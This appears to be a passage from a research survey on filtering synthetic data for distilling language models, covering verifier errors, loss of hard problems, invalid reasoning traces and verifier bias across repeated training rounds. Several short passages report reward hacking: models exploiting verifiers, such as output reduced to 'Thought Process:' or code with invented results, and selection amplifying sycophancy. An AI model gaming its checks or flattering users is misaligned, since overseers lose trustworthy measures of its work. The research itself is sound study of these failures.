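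Comparing studies suggests that unfiltered data is safer when the teacher is stronger than the student, but that filtering can still be useful. Unfiltered data improved the students by 25 points in CLI-Universe and by 7 to 10 points in Terminal-Universe. Terminal-Universe also directly compares two sources of unfiltered data. Training on the original public trajectories lowered the student's score from 46.2 to 40.3 percent, while training on Qwen3.7-Max's new attempts at the recovered tasks raised it to 52.9 percent. That difference is well outside the margins of error, but the comparison doesn't show how filtering would have affected either set.

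In principle, filtering matters more when a model trains on its own outputs. The model already matches the distribution of its unfiltered samples, so anything new it learns must come mainly from the selection. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports an extreme case in which GLM-4.6 trained on its own agent trajectories. Its average score on five benchmarks was 40.5 percent before training, 42.1 percent after training on filtered trajectories and 20.5 percent after training on unfiltered ones. On SWE-bench, it solved 61.8 percent of the problems after filtered training and 9.0 percent after unfiltered training. The paper lists 1,181 queries for both sets, so dataset size doesn't explain the gap.

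A lack of new information would explain why a model fails to improve, but not why it loses half its score. The unfiltered trajectories presumably contained failures, such as broken tool calls or long loops, that were worse than GLM-4.6's usual mistakes. Lee and Liang saw much milder harm from unfiltered self-generated data, and only in code.

The students also differed in how well they could already do the task, a sixth difference that none of these experiments isolates. Qwen3-32B solved almost nothing on Terminal-Bench before training and clearly did better when trained without the failures. Qwen3.5-27B started at 46.2 percent, and the failures hardly affected it on the simpler tasks. On the Countdown puzzles, correct examples also mattered most for students that couldn't solve any at the start. GLM-4.6 is an exception, since it was already a capable agent but the failures hurt its results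 the most.

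## What good data does a filter discard, and what flaws does it pass?

A filter that improves a student model on average can still make harmful mistakes. It discards correct examples, disproportionately on hard problems, and keeps examples with flaws its check can't detect. Two filters with the same error rates can therefore affect the student quite differently, depending on which examples they misjudge.

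### The shift towards easy problems

Suppose half of the 100,000 outputs in the running example answer easy problems, which the teacher gets right 90 percent of the time. The other half answer hard problems, which it gets right 50 percent of the time. Overall accuracy is still 70 percent.

The table shows which outputs different filters would keep, assuming for simplicity that none accepts a wrong one. The "uneven" verifier, from the survey by Gupta and Joshi, rejected 0.6 percent of correct outputs on the easiest problems and 49 percent on the hardest. The filter in the last row keeps an output only if three such verifiers, with independent errors, all accept it.

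| Filter | Easy outputs kept | Hard outputs kept | Hard share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50% |
| Perfect verifier | 45,000 | 25,000 | 36% |
| One uneven verifier | 44,730 | 12,750 | 22% |
| Three uneven verifiers, unanimous | 44,195 | 3,316 | 7% |

Even the perfect verifier reduces the share of hard problems, and the imperfect ones reduce it much further. All three filtered sets have 100 percent label quality, so a developer who tracked only that measure would miss the change.

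Some developers filter whole questions instead, keeping those that the teacher solves often enough. If the teacher tries each question four times, requiring at least two successes keeps 99.6 percent of the easy questions and 69 percent of the hard ones. Requiring all four keeps 66 percent of the easy questions and only 6 percent of the hard ones.

### Higher accuracy, fewer problems within reach

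*Pair-In, Pair-Out* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested question filters of this kind with PIPO, a method that speeds up a language model by having it read and write tokens in pairs. In the last stage of training, the student writes its own answers and learns from a teacher's token probabilities on them. The team kept only questions that the teacher had solved in at least 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of four attempts, and trained a 4-billion-parameter student at each cutoff.

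The student's average accuracy rose with every increase in the cutoff, but the share of test questions it solved at least once in four tries peaked at the 50 percent cutoff. Tan and colleagues suggest that the teacher gives more reliable guidance on questions it can solve, but that the strictest cutoffs remove the hard questions that would widen the range of problems the student can solve.

The experiment used the teacher's attempts only to select questions, not as examples for the student to copy, so the decline at strict cutoffs can't come from losing good solutions to imitate. It could come from losing hard questions or from having fewer questions overall, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. The tests are also small, so solving one more AIME problem raises the four-try score, averaged over four benchmarks, by 0.8 points.

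The best cutoff depends on how the developer will use the student. If users see a single answer, average accuracy matters most. If a program will pick the best of several answers, or if reinforcement learning comes next, it may matter more that the student occasionally solves hard problems.

Filtering for correctness doesn't have to narrow a student's range. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) describes a way to write more demanding tests for programs. After the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 5,000 programs that passed such tests, its first-try score fell slightly, but it solved notably more problems within five or ten tries. Training on 5,000 random programs lowered the first-try score more and helped less with repeated tries. This filter selected individual programs, whereas the PIPO filter removed whole questions for being hard.

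A filter can also discard variety among the correct answers to a question. When Tan and colleagues trained an earlier stage of their student on only the shortest correct answer to each question, the student's four-try score fell from 65.0 to 59.9 percent and its average accuracy from 45.3 to 42.9 percent. But this also cut the dataset to roughly a third, which may explain some of the drop.

### A middle cutoff for training reward models

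The trade-off also arises when the student is a verifier. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (*RM-Distiller*, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model to tell better answers from worse ones. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, improved a poor answer with as few changes as possible, then scored the new version out of 10 on the same scale as the original. The team kept the pair only if the gap between the scores exceeded a cutoff. The table gives the student's accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models.

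| Cutoff for the score gap | Hard comparisons | Average of four categories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4 | 76.9 |
| 1 | 52.9 | 79.0 |
| 2 | 54.2 | 79.9 |
| 3 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
| 4 | 52.6 | 79.9 |

(The paper prints 79.2 as the average for the loosest cutoff, but its own category scores average 76.9.)

A loose cutoff lets in pairs where the rewriting barely improved the answer. A tight one removes the subtle pairs, which play the same role here as hard problems do in mathematics. The score on hard comparisons fits this account, since it fell 2.4 points between the last two cutoffs. But the average scores at those cutoffs differ by only 0.3 points, and a second training run could easily reverse their order, so the evidence against a tight cutoff is weaker than the evidence against a loose one.

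### Correct answers in an unexpected form

Filters that use a fixed rule lose good data because an answer checker can reject a correct answer whose form differs from the key's. Some equivalences also depend on context. Huang and colleagues give the example of 0.5π and 90°, which a program can treat as equal only if it takes into account that the question is about an angle.

*TinyV* (2025) examined 226,000 answers that one such checker had marked as wrong and found that 38.5 percent were correct. The checker had usually rejected these because of differences in language, formatting or notation. This is compatible with the finding of Huang and colleagues that checkers reject about 14 percent of correct answers. If a teacher is right 82 percent of the time, and a checker rejects 14 percent of its correct answers and all of its wrong ones, then 39 percent of the rejected answers are correct. That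 share rises with the teacher's accuracy.

These errors are also more common on hard problems. The checkers that Huang and colleagues tested accepted only 78 percent of the correct answers on a difficult mathematics dataset and less than 60 percent on general science questions. They also rejected more of the correct answers written by stronger models, apparently because those models solve problems whose answers are complicated to write down.

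Small choices in the checking software greatly affect which answers pass. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of popular checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the same set of equivalent answers. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. Li and colleagues recommend reporting the exact checker version with any released dataset, because "correct" means only that this version accepted the answer.

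Having a language model recheck the answers that a rule-based filter rejects recovers some of the correct ones. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the combined filter accepted about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers than the rules alone, and more than 98 percent of the answers it accepted were still right. A model trained by reinforcement learning with the combined filter scored 57.3 percent on mathematics tests, compared with 55.0 percent for one trained with the rules alone.

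### Right answers with invalid reasoning

Filters also pass flawed examples, an error that is harder to notice because these examples look like successes. Measuring how often bad reasoning leads to a right answer requires problems where a program can check every step. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used iGSM, a generator of school-style word problems that records which quantities each step should use. They trained a small model (124 million parameters) from scratch on valid traces for problems with up to 15 operations, then tested it on longer ones. The table gives the model's results on 4,096 problems at each length.

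| Operations | Right answer | Right answer, valid trace | Right answer, invalid trace | Invalid share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 98.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 77.0% | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 39.7% | 18.3% | 31.6% |

The middle columns are shares of all problems. The last column is a share of the right answers only, so it shows what share of the traces kept by a filter that checks final answers would be invalid. At 23 operations, almost a third of the kept traces would be invalid, even though label quality measured by final answers would be perfect.

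Most of the invalid traces at 23 operations either broke the expected format or used a wrong quantity in some step. None contained an arithmetic mistake. In one of the paper's examples, each salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A trace that adds the number of manatees instead of the number of glands gets the right total by coincidence. Half of the invalid traces would pass any check of format and arithmetic, and a verifier could catch them only by comparing each step with the problem.

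Correct answers by chance are unusually likely in this setting. All the arithmetic is modulo 23, so there are only 23 possible answers, and a model that always answered zero would be right about 15 percent of the time. Problems with a wider range of answers should have fewer chance matches. The model is also tiny, so the exact percentages won't carry over to large teachers, but the direction of the effect probably will, because longer solutions offer more chances to go wrong.

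How much these flaws would harm a student is less clear. Puduppully and colleagues didn't train a student on the invalid traces, but they did train models on traces they had deliberately damaged. Scrambling the tokens in the first 10 percent of each trace's sentences did no harm, even though the model never wrote a valid trace. Scrambling 30 percent lowered accuracy at 20 operations from 83.3 to 43.5 percent. Training on traces from unrelated problems gave an accuracy of 16.5 percent, slightly below the 18.0 percent of a model trained without traces. As in the experiments with wrong answers, limited damage did little harm, but the students needed most of the trace to be sound.

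### Traces written with the answer in view

MinervaRL, described earlier, shows the model the answers to problems it keeps failing and asks for reasoning that leads to them. This is a common remedy, and the resulting reasoning nearly always passes an answer check. But Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* that such reasoning can be very poor training data.

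Qwen3-8B wrote traces for 935 mathematics problems, once with the answer hidden and once with it shown. A filter kept only the traces with correct answers, and copies of the same model were trained on each set. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Test | Answer hidden | Answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| School problems (GSM8K) | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| University-level science | 48.7 | 38.5 |
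| Competition problems (MATH-500) | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 |

The loss was about 16 points on MATH-500 and 27 on AIME, the hardest of these tests. There was no loss on the easiest level of MATH-500. The model had scored 95.2 percent on MATH-500 before this training, so training on the traces with the answer hidden had no effect, while training on the others made the model much worse.

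Traces written with the answer in view produced a worse student because of their reasoning, not because they were shorter. When Lee and colleagues cut the other traces to the same length, the student trained on them still scored 95.0 percent. A teacher that knows the answer tends to state it early and then justify it, which a student can't do on a new problem. The student trained on that teacher's traces also failed to finish 7.4 percent of the problems, against 0.4 percent for the other student.

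Two further experiments support this explanation:

- The team trained one student on the traces that stated the answer in the first fifth of the reasoning, and another on the rest. The first scored 64.2 percent and the second 86.2 percent. Deleting the single line that first stated the answer, typically 1.4 percent of the trace, raised the first student's score to 88.8 percent.
- Asking the teacher to derive the answer before stating it raised the student's score from 78.9 to 90.7 percent. With more neutral instructions, the score reached about 94 percent, even though the teacher could still see the answer.

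The penalty ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points across the eight models that trained on their own traces. It also appeared when Qwen3-8B trained on traces from other model families, and in programming, where the kept solutions passed their tests. Showing the answer only for problems the teacher had failed, as developers usually do, still led to a 4-point penalty. There was no penalty on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science. That may explain why MinervaRL can benefit from this remedy, since its tasks mostly involve choosing codes from a catalogue. Its filter against leaks may also help.

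In both this study and that of Yu and colleagues, a correct final answer was a poor indicator of whether the reasoning was worth imitating. Yu and colleagues' students learned nearly as much from wrong answers as from right ones, while the student here got much worse even though every answer it trained on was right.

### Examples that please the verifier

Selecting outputs that a learned verifier scores highly also selects for the verifier's mistakes. Suppose the score is an output's true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. Then, on average, error accounts for half of the amount by which a top-scoring output exceeds the mean score. Drawing more candidates raises the top score, but the error in it grows as fast as the quality.

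Random errors would only make the developer gain less than expected, but a filter's errors often follow a pattern, such as a preference for confident or flattering answers. The selected data then contain more and more such answers. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested this with a popular reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. The researchers generated several answers to each prompt, kept the highest-scoring one, and fine-tuned on it. This suppressed some kinds of misbehaviour but systematically amplified sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

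Gupta and Joshi's survey describes an experiment in which researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model to score well on a process reward model, which scores individual steps of reasoning. When they rephrased the trained model's responses, 43 percent of the gain in reward disappeared, so the scores apparently depended on wording as well as logic.

A verifier that does well on a labelled test set can still pass flawed answers. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to recognise correct answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Fine-tuning raised the share it recognised from 49 to 62 percent and made its verdicts more precise. A model trained by reinforcement learning with this improved verifier peaked at 55.6 percent on mathematics tests, compared with 57.3 percent with the original. During training, the model had found patterns that the improved verifier wrongly accepted.

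Reinforcement learning tests a verifier more harshly than filtering does, because the model keeps adapting to whatever the verifier accepts. In one case Gupta and Joshi describe, 94 percent of a model's outputs eventually consisted of only the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as correct. A teacher that doesn't change would rarely write this, so filtering its outputs once is less risky. The risk grows with the number of candidates per prompt and with each cycle of retraining on filtered outputs. A developer should therefore evaluate the student with a different check from the one that selected its data, preferably one that doesn't share the verifier's weaknesses.

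### Different standards for different difficulty levels

The simplest way to keep hard problems in the data is to filter each difficulty level separately. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) did this when training BAGEL, a text-and-image model, on its own reasoning. Filtered data worked better at every level than 5,000 random unfiltered examples per level. The gain was largest on the hardest mathematics tasks, where the success rate rose from 16 to 23 percent. The experiment shows that filtering matters most where errors are common, but it didn't compare separate filtering with a single cutoff for all levels.

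The earlier arithmetic suggests using a stricter cutoff for hard problems, even though a looser one would keep more of them. If the teacher is right only 10 percent of the time, the illustrative verifier leaves a dataset that is 33 percent correct, while requiring three such independent verifiers to agree raises that to 91 percent. The unanimous filter accepts only about one output in 12, so the developer needs more attempts to compensate.

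*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes a set of reinforcement learning problems filtered by standards that varied by subject. The researchers measured how often a weak and a strong model solved each problem, and dropped those the weak model almost always solved. In science, where they considered the answer checks less reliable, they also required the strong model's success rate to be at least 50 percentage points higher than the weak one's.

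*Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives harder problems more attempts. In its example, each problem gets 2 attempts, the harder ones get 10 more, and the hardest get another 100. If the teacher solves a problem 2 percent of the time, the chance of at least one correct solution is 4 percent after 2 attempts and 90 percent after all 112.

Extra attempts give learned verifiers more chances to accept a wrong solution. If the teacher can never solve a problem, even the unanimous filter has a 59 percent chance of accepting at least one wrong solution in 112 attempts.

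### Repairing failed traces with hints

A developer can also help the teacher past the point where it gets stuck, without showing it the answer. Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* for 2,500 competition problems, many of which required a proof. Their teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, solved only 768 of them unaided.

Their method, SPLICE, adds a tutor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has a reference solution to each problem. It works as follows:

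1. The teacher attempts the problem, and the tutor compares its solution with the reference.
2. If the solution is wrong, the program deletes everything after the last useful paragraph of the trace.
3. The tutor writes a hint in the teacher's own style, and the program inserts it at that point.
4. The teacher continues from the hint. If it makes no progress, the next hint reveals more, up to working out the single step where the teacher is stuck.

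The tutor judges each finished solution several times, and the trace enters the dataset only if every verdict is positive. Because the program deletes failed passages, the student sees one continuous solution. The team obtained 2,130 accepted traces, 1,362 of them with at least one hint. They then removed 121 traces with technical defects, such as badly shortened reasoning.

The table compares Qwen3-4B-Instruct students trained on three sets of traces. Proof scores are out of 7, averaged over 45 olympiad problems.

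| Training data | Traces | AIME accuracy | Proof score | Proofs scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unaided attempts | 2,500 | 60.6% | 0.97 | 20 of 1,440 |
| Correct unaided attempts | 768 | 59.9% | 1.04 | 29 of 1,440 |
| Traces with spliced hints | 2,009 | 64.4% | 1.15 | 41 of 1,440 |

Ordinary filtering removed more than two thirds of the data and left the AIME score about the same. Repairing the failed attempts worked better than keeping or discarding them. It raised the AIME score by 3.9 points compared with training on all unaided attempts (95 percent interval 1.0 to 6.9). It also raised the proof score by 0.11 compared with training on only the correct unaided attempts, but that gain is less certain because its interval runs from −0.01 to 0.23. Both intervals account for the choice of test problems but not for variation between training runs.

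The hints avoid most of the problems caused by showing the teacher the answer, presumably because the teacher isn't given the reference and still has to find the next steps itself. Too much help seemed to cause a similar problem, though. When Mahdavi and colleagues removed another 219 traces in which even the strongest hints had led to no progress, the student finished 927 of its 1,440 proof attempts without intervention, up from 820, but its accuracy hardly changed.

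SPLICE needs a reference solution for every problem and a tutor stronger than the teacher, and the team didn't test how much weaker the tutor could be. It also failed on 370 problems, where the teacher ignored or contradicted every hint. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) proposes another use for problems that a model never solves. It identifies the reasoning required in each problem's verified solution, then generates new problems that need the same reasoning but that the model can sometimes solve.

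## Does the teacher or the verifier limit how good the student can become?

A student can become better than its teacher, as the common-sense students trained on GPT-3's output did. This is partly because training averages out mistakes that follow no pattern. A verifier can also add information that the teacher's output doesn't contain. How much each of these improves the student depends on whether the developer filters once or repeatedly, with each student generating the training data for the next.

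### Averaging out random mistakes

A student that always gives its most likely answer can be more accurate than its training data. If the teacher answers a question correctly 40 percent of the time and its wrong answers all differ, the student will answer it correctly every time.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that a model that perfectly imitates its sources can't beat the best of them on average when it samples normally. It sometimes can at a low sampling temperature, which favours the most likely outputs. They tested this by training models on human chess games. Models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 played at a level of about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, which the team attributed to a lack of diversity in its data.

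Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that a model can become much more accurate than the sources it learns from. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on invented facts from simulated sources. Each source had only 20 percent of the facts right and made its own random errors. With 100 sources, the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as the sources.

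A student can outperform a single teacher if the teacher's mistakes vary from prompt to prompt. *Multistage Collaborative Knowledge Distillation from a Large Language Model* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) provides an early example with language models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, given 30 solved examples, marked the grammatical structure of sentences or labelled the words in short requests such as flight queries. T5-Base, a student with 220 million parameters, trained on these unfiltered labels and beat the teacher on all four datasets, by 1.4 to 4.9 points.

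To find out why, Zhao and colleagues set aside 100 sentences that the teacher had analysed almost perfectly and 100 that it had analysed badly, then trained a new student on the rest. The new student agreed with the teacher on most of the good analyses but not on the bad ones. The teacher's correct labels followed a pattern that a student could learn from other sentences. A student could only memorise the mistakes one by one, which did little harm to its analyses of new sentences.

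The team then used the students as teachers. They split the data in half, trained a student on each half, and had each one relabel the half it hadn't seen, because it would mostly have repeated memorised labels on its own half. On biomedical text, the score rose from 60.0 for GPT-3.5 to 63.8 for an ordinary student and 67.5 after three stages. A fourth stage added at most one point on any dataset.

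### What a verifier adds

Averaging fails when the teacher's most common answer is wrong. Suppose that in 100 attempts at a problem, the teacher gives the right answer 30 times, one wrong answer 50 times and various other wrong answers 20 times. A student that learns these proportions and picks the most likely answer will always get this problem wrong.

The illustrative verifier would keep 27 of the right answers, 10 copies of the popular wrong one and 4 of the others. The right answer is now the most common, so the student learns it. The teacher's output did not identify that answer as correct, so the information must have come from the verifier. But if the verifier accepts 83 percent of wrong answers, as one did with a strong teacher's mistakes, about 41 copies of the popular wrong answer remain and the student still learns that answer. The student also learns it if the verifier is usually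 reliable but accepts this particular mistake every time.

Checking final answers can also help decide which of a teacher's adjustments deserve more weight. In *Dr. OPD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a student writes its own answers, and a teacher's probabilities indicate how to adjust each token. The standard method weights every adjustment equally, but *Dr. OPD* gives more weight to those that should make correct final answers more likely, judging by which of the student's attempts were right. A 1.7-billion-parameter student trained this way scored 35.0 on mathematics tests, 9.7 points higher than with equal weights and slightly above the 34.1 scored by its 4-billion-parameter teacher.

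In pretraining, too, a stronger teacher doesn't reliably produce a stronger student. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that weaker teachers can improve stronger students, and that making a teacher larger or training it for longer sometimes makes the student worse.

### The teacher's confidence is a poor verifier

Developers could save a lot of money if the teacher's own probabilities showed which outputs were right. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested how well such probabilities separate right from wrong. A student wrote 16 attempts at each question, and the team compared right and wrong attempts at the same question by this score:

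score = log P_teacher(attempt) − log P_student(attempt)

The standard method of distilling on a student's own outputs pushes the student towards attempts that the teacher scores highly. On mathematics, the teacher scored the wrong attempt above the correct one for 22 to 39 percent of the prompts, depending on the models. On SuperGPQA, a test of general knowledge, the figure was about 38 percent for the two Gemma teachers. For the Qwen3 teachers it rose with size, from 60 percent at 8 billion parameters to 62 percent at 14 billion and 66 percent at 32 billion. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the Qwen3 teachers did worse than chance.

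Zhan and colleagues describe this as the teacher assigning higher likelihood to wrong answers, but the score also depends on the student's probabilities. The score is also a sum over all tokens, so the length of an attempt can affect it. The teacher was scoring another model's writing, whereas a developer filtering teacher outputs would have the teacher score its own.

The evidence on models scoring their own outputs is mixed. The eigenvalue teacher described earlier was no more accurate on the answers it ranked highest than on average, although Llama-2 did select useful summaries from its own output. Zhao and colleagues had a student relabel the training data and kept the quarter of labels it was most confident in. The next student's score rose from 72.1 to 73.1 on news text but fell from 89.5 to 70.8 on one set of short requests. Losing three quarters of the data may explain some of that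 fall. Even so, a developer without trusted labels couldn't tell in advance whether this filtering would help or hurt.

A more basic limit on confidence is that it comes from the same parameters as the output. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026) prove in *From Collapse to Improvement* that, for a broad class of learning problems, if a second dataset is generated from the first by a known process, with no new information about the truth, then anything learned from the second could have been learned at least as well from the first. Picking the likeliest answer can still help because it makes better use of information the model already has, but the model can't keep learning new facts this way.

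### A filter with a slightly wrong target

A verifier does bring in outside information, including whatever is wrong with it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, by Yi, Liu and colleagues, works out what happens when a model trains repeatedly on its own filtered output. The paper analyses linear regression, where each observation is

y = x·θ* + noise

and the model tries to estimate the true coefficients θ*. It makes a first estimate from real data. In each later round, it generates synthetic observations from its current estimate, a verifier filters them, and the model is fitted again to the accepted ones alone.

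The verifier has its own approximate coefficients, θ_c, which the paper calls its knowledge centre. It accepts an observation if

|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r·‖x‖ + a constant

The verifier's bias is the distance between θ_c and θ*, and a smaller r makes the verifier stricter. The only information the model receives from the verifier is which observations passed.

The simplest case is estimating a single number. Suppose the true average of some measurement is 50, and measurements have a standard deviation σ of 10. The verifier is centred on 52, so its bias is 2. A loose version accepts values within 20 of its centre (32 to 72), and a strict version accepts values within 10 (42 to 62).

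With n₀ real measurements, the first estimate has an expected squared error of σ²/n₀. After one filtered round with n₁ accepted synthetic values, it is approximately

σ² · [ m₂/n₁ + m₂²/n₀ + m₁² + m₁m₃/n₀ ]

Here m₁ is how many standard deviations the filter shifts the average of values drawn around the truth, and m₂ is the share of their variance that remains after filtering. m₃ measures skew, and its term is tiny in this example.

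The first term in the error formula, the synthetic variance, comes from generating a finite number of values and vanishes as n₁ grows. The rest is the verification error, which consists of the squared bias that the filter introduces and the random error left over from the real data. The filter shrinks this random error because m₂ is below 1. The table gives the verification error for 100 real measurements.

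| Estimate | Remaining random error | Squared bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| One round, loose filter | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| One round, strict filter | 0.08 | 2.02 | 2.10 |

The loose filter improves the estimate, while the strict filter makes it worse by pulling it further towards 52. With an unbiased verifier, the strict filter would do better, with a total error of 0.08 against 0.60 for the loose one. The best strictness therefore depends on the verifier's bias, which the developer usually doesn't know. The amount of synthetic data also matters. With only 100 accepted values, the synthetic variance would add 0.77 to the loose filter's error, and using the real data alone would have given a better estimate.

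### Repeating the filter

Now suppose there are only a few real measurements and the first estimate is 44. The next table shows the estimate over repeated rounds, each with enough synthetic data to make the random error in the estimate negligible.

| Round | No filter | Loose filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| 1 | 44.0 | 46.1 | 49.7 |
| 2 | 44.0 | 47.6 | 51.3 |
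| 5 | 44.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| 10 | 44.0 | 51.5 | 52.0 |
| 20 | 44.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |

With either filter, the estimate rises past the true value and converges to 52. The starting point doesn't change this limit. Close to 52, each round leaves 29 percent of the remaining distance with the strict filter and 77 percent with the loose one, so the estimate converges faster with the strict filter.

Yi and colleagues prove that, for regression with any number of coefficients, the estimate converges to θ_c regardless of the real data, provided that the number of accepted synthetic examples keeps growing. If the verifier is unbiased, θ_c is the true value, but the estimate takes many rounds to reach it, even with unlimited synthetic data.

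In the example, the estimate starts 6 away from the truth and ends 2 away, so the filter helps. If the first estimate had been 49, the same process would have left it further from the truth than it started. With the loose filter, it would first have improved to 49.7, so a developer who checked only the first round would have wrongly concluded that more rounds would help.

Another result is that if the verifier rejects values on only one side, the estimate never settles. For example, if it drops only values above a limit, the estimate drifts downwards without bound. By analogy, a filter that removes only long answers could make a model's answers shorter every round.

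### Digits and summaries

The paper's experiment with handwritten digits shows both the early gains and the later reversal. The generator started from only 500 real images. In each round, a verifier network trained to tell real images from generated ones selected the best 10 percent of the new images of each digit, and the generator trained on those. The team scored the images by Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much a set of generated images differs from real ones, so lower is better. After 40 rounds with the strongest verifier, the best generator scored 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. With weaker verifiers, the images stopped improving early or got worse.

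A different measure, based on how well the generator accounts for real test images, improved for 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse. It settled at about 111, compared with 92 for the generator trained on all the real images (lower is better). The team increased the synthetic data by 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 images per round. Larger increases sped up the early improvement but led to about the same final score. The digits kept getting sharper even as the score worsened, so anyone judging the images by eye would have missed the decline.

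The summarisation experiment used SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. In each of 15 rounds, it summarised news articles and then trained on the 12.5 percent of its summaries that shared the most words with professional ones. Its test score rose over the early rounds and then levelled off. Without a filter, the score stayed near its starting value. This is weaker support for the theory, because the filter and the test used the same measure, so the verifier had no bias relative to the test. The plateau probably had another cause, such as the model's size or the narrow selection of articles whose summaries passed.

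### When the verifier takes over from the teacher

The theory implies that over repeated rounds the verifier, not the teacher, determines what the student learns. A better teacher gives the student a better starting point, but the teacher's influence fades with each round, while the verifier's bias remains. Developers who plan many rounds should therefore put more of their effort into the verifier and look harder for systematic errors in it than they would for a single round.

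This applies only when each student generates the data for the next. Most of the distillation projects described so far filter a fixed teacher's output once. The student then ends up somewhere between the teacher and the verifier (halfway, in the theory by Dohmatob and colleagues), and the teacher's accuracy and coverage matter a great deal.

### Why language models may behave differently

Two differences between the regression model and a language model could slow the drift in language models or stop it early. First, the regression model has one correct set of coefficients, and its verifier favours outputs near one particular point. A question put to a language model can have many good answers, and a verifier that accepts all of them doesn't pull the student towards a single point. Second, the regression is refitted from scratch on filtered data in every round, while a fine-tuned language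 model keeps much of what it learned in pretraining.

How much the student can improve also depends on whether the verifier repeats its mistakes. Suppose a model is right 70 percent of the time, trains on its own outputs filtered by the illustrative verifier, and reproduces the mix of right and wrong outputs in its training data. If the verifier's errors are random each time, each round multiplies the odds of a correct output by 4.5, and the share of correct outputs rises from 70 percent to 91.3, 97.9 and then 99.5 percent. In that case, an imperfect verifier sets no limit. But if it always accepts the same fifth of the wrong outputs and rejects the same tenth of the right ones, the second round removes nothing new, and the share stays at 91.3 percent.

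*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses random verifier errors in reinforcement learning. It finds that these errors slow learning, but that the model should eventually reach the same accuracy as with a perfect verifier, as long as the true accept rate exceeds the false accept rate. The paper's programming experiments confirmed that learning reverses when the false accept rate is higher. However, real training runs end before the noise has fully averaged out. Gupta and Joshi report that, with accept rates 30 points apart, the model in that study scored about 15 or 16, compared with 20.8 with a perfect verifier.

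Repeated mistakes can do far more damage. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on decimal sums with deliberately flawed verifiers. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format only delayed learning. Accepting near misses stopped progress early, because after about 50 steps nearly all of the model's wrong answers passed. When the verifier accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3 percent, against 85.6 percent with a clean verifier. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, because the model wrote code with an invented output instead of doing the sum.

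These results agree with the regression theory that a verifier's systematic errors determine the outcome, but they show that the outcome can be much worse than the verifier's initial error rate suggests.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that what developers observe during training is generally not enough to identify the wrong answers a verifier accepts. Developers need separate correctness checks to find them, and even partial checks reduced these errors in the paper's experiments.

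### Adding fresh real data

New real data in each round can stop the drift. Bakshi and Chakraborty analyse a simple next-word model that trains on a mix of real and synthetic examples without a verifier. If each round has n examples, of which a share α are new and real, the squared error settles at

R₀ / (1 − (1 − 1/n)·(1 − α)²)

where R₀ is the error after the first, fully real round. With 1,000 examples per round, the error grows to 1,000 times R₀ if all later data are synthetic, but only to 5.2 times if a tenth are real and 1.3 times if half are. If the number of examples also grows from round to round, any fixed share of real data eventually brings the error to zero.

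They also consider a classifier that tries to keep the real examples and discard the synthetic ones. If it keeps 90 percent of the real examples and 20 percent of the synthetic ones, the real share rises from a tenth to a third, but only 270 of the 1,000 examples remain. Their formulas then give a final error of 6.6 times R₀, which is higher than without the classifier, because shrinking the dataset raises the error more than the better mix lowers it.

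Real data also change the conclusion about strictness. In the example with the biased verifier, the estimate settles at 52 with either filter when there are no real data. If new, unfiltered measurements make up a tenth of the training data in every round, it settles at 51.7 with the strict filter and 51.3 with the loose one. If they make up half, it settles at 50.8 and 50.4, respectively. The looser filter ends closer to the truth because it pulls the estimate less strongly towards the verifier's centre, so the real measurements have more influence.

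## What can a student inherit that no verifier checks for?

A biased verifier changes the student through the property it checks, but the student can also learn things the verifier doesn't check. The verifier checks each example separately for one stated property, such as whether the final answer is right. The student trains on all the examples together, so it can learn patterns that appear only in how often the teacher writes one thing rather than another.

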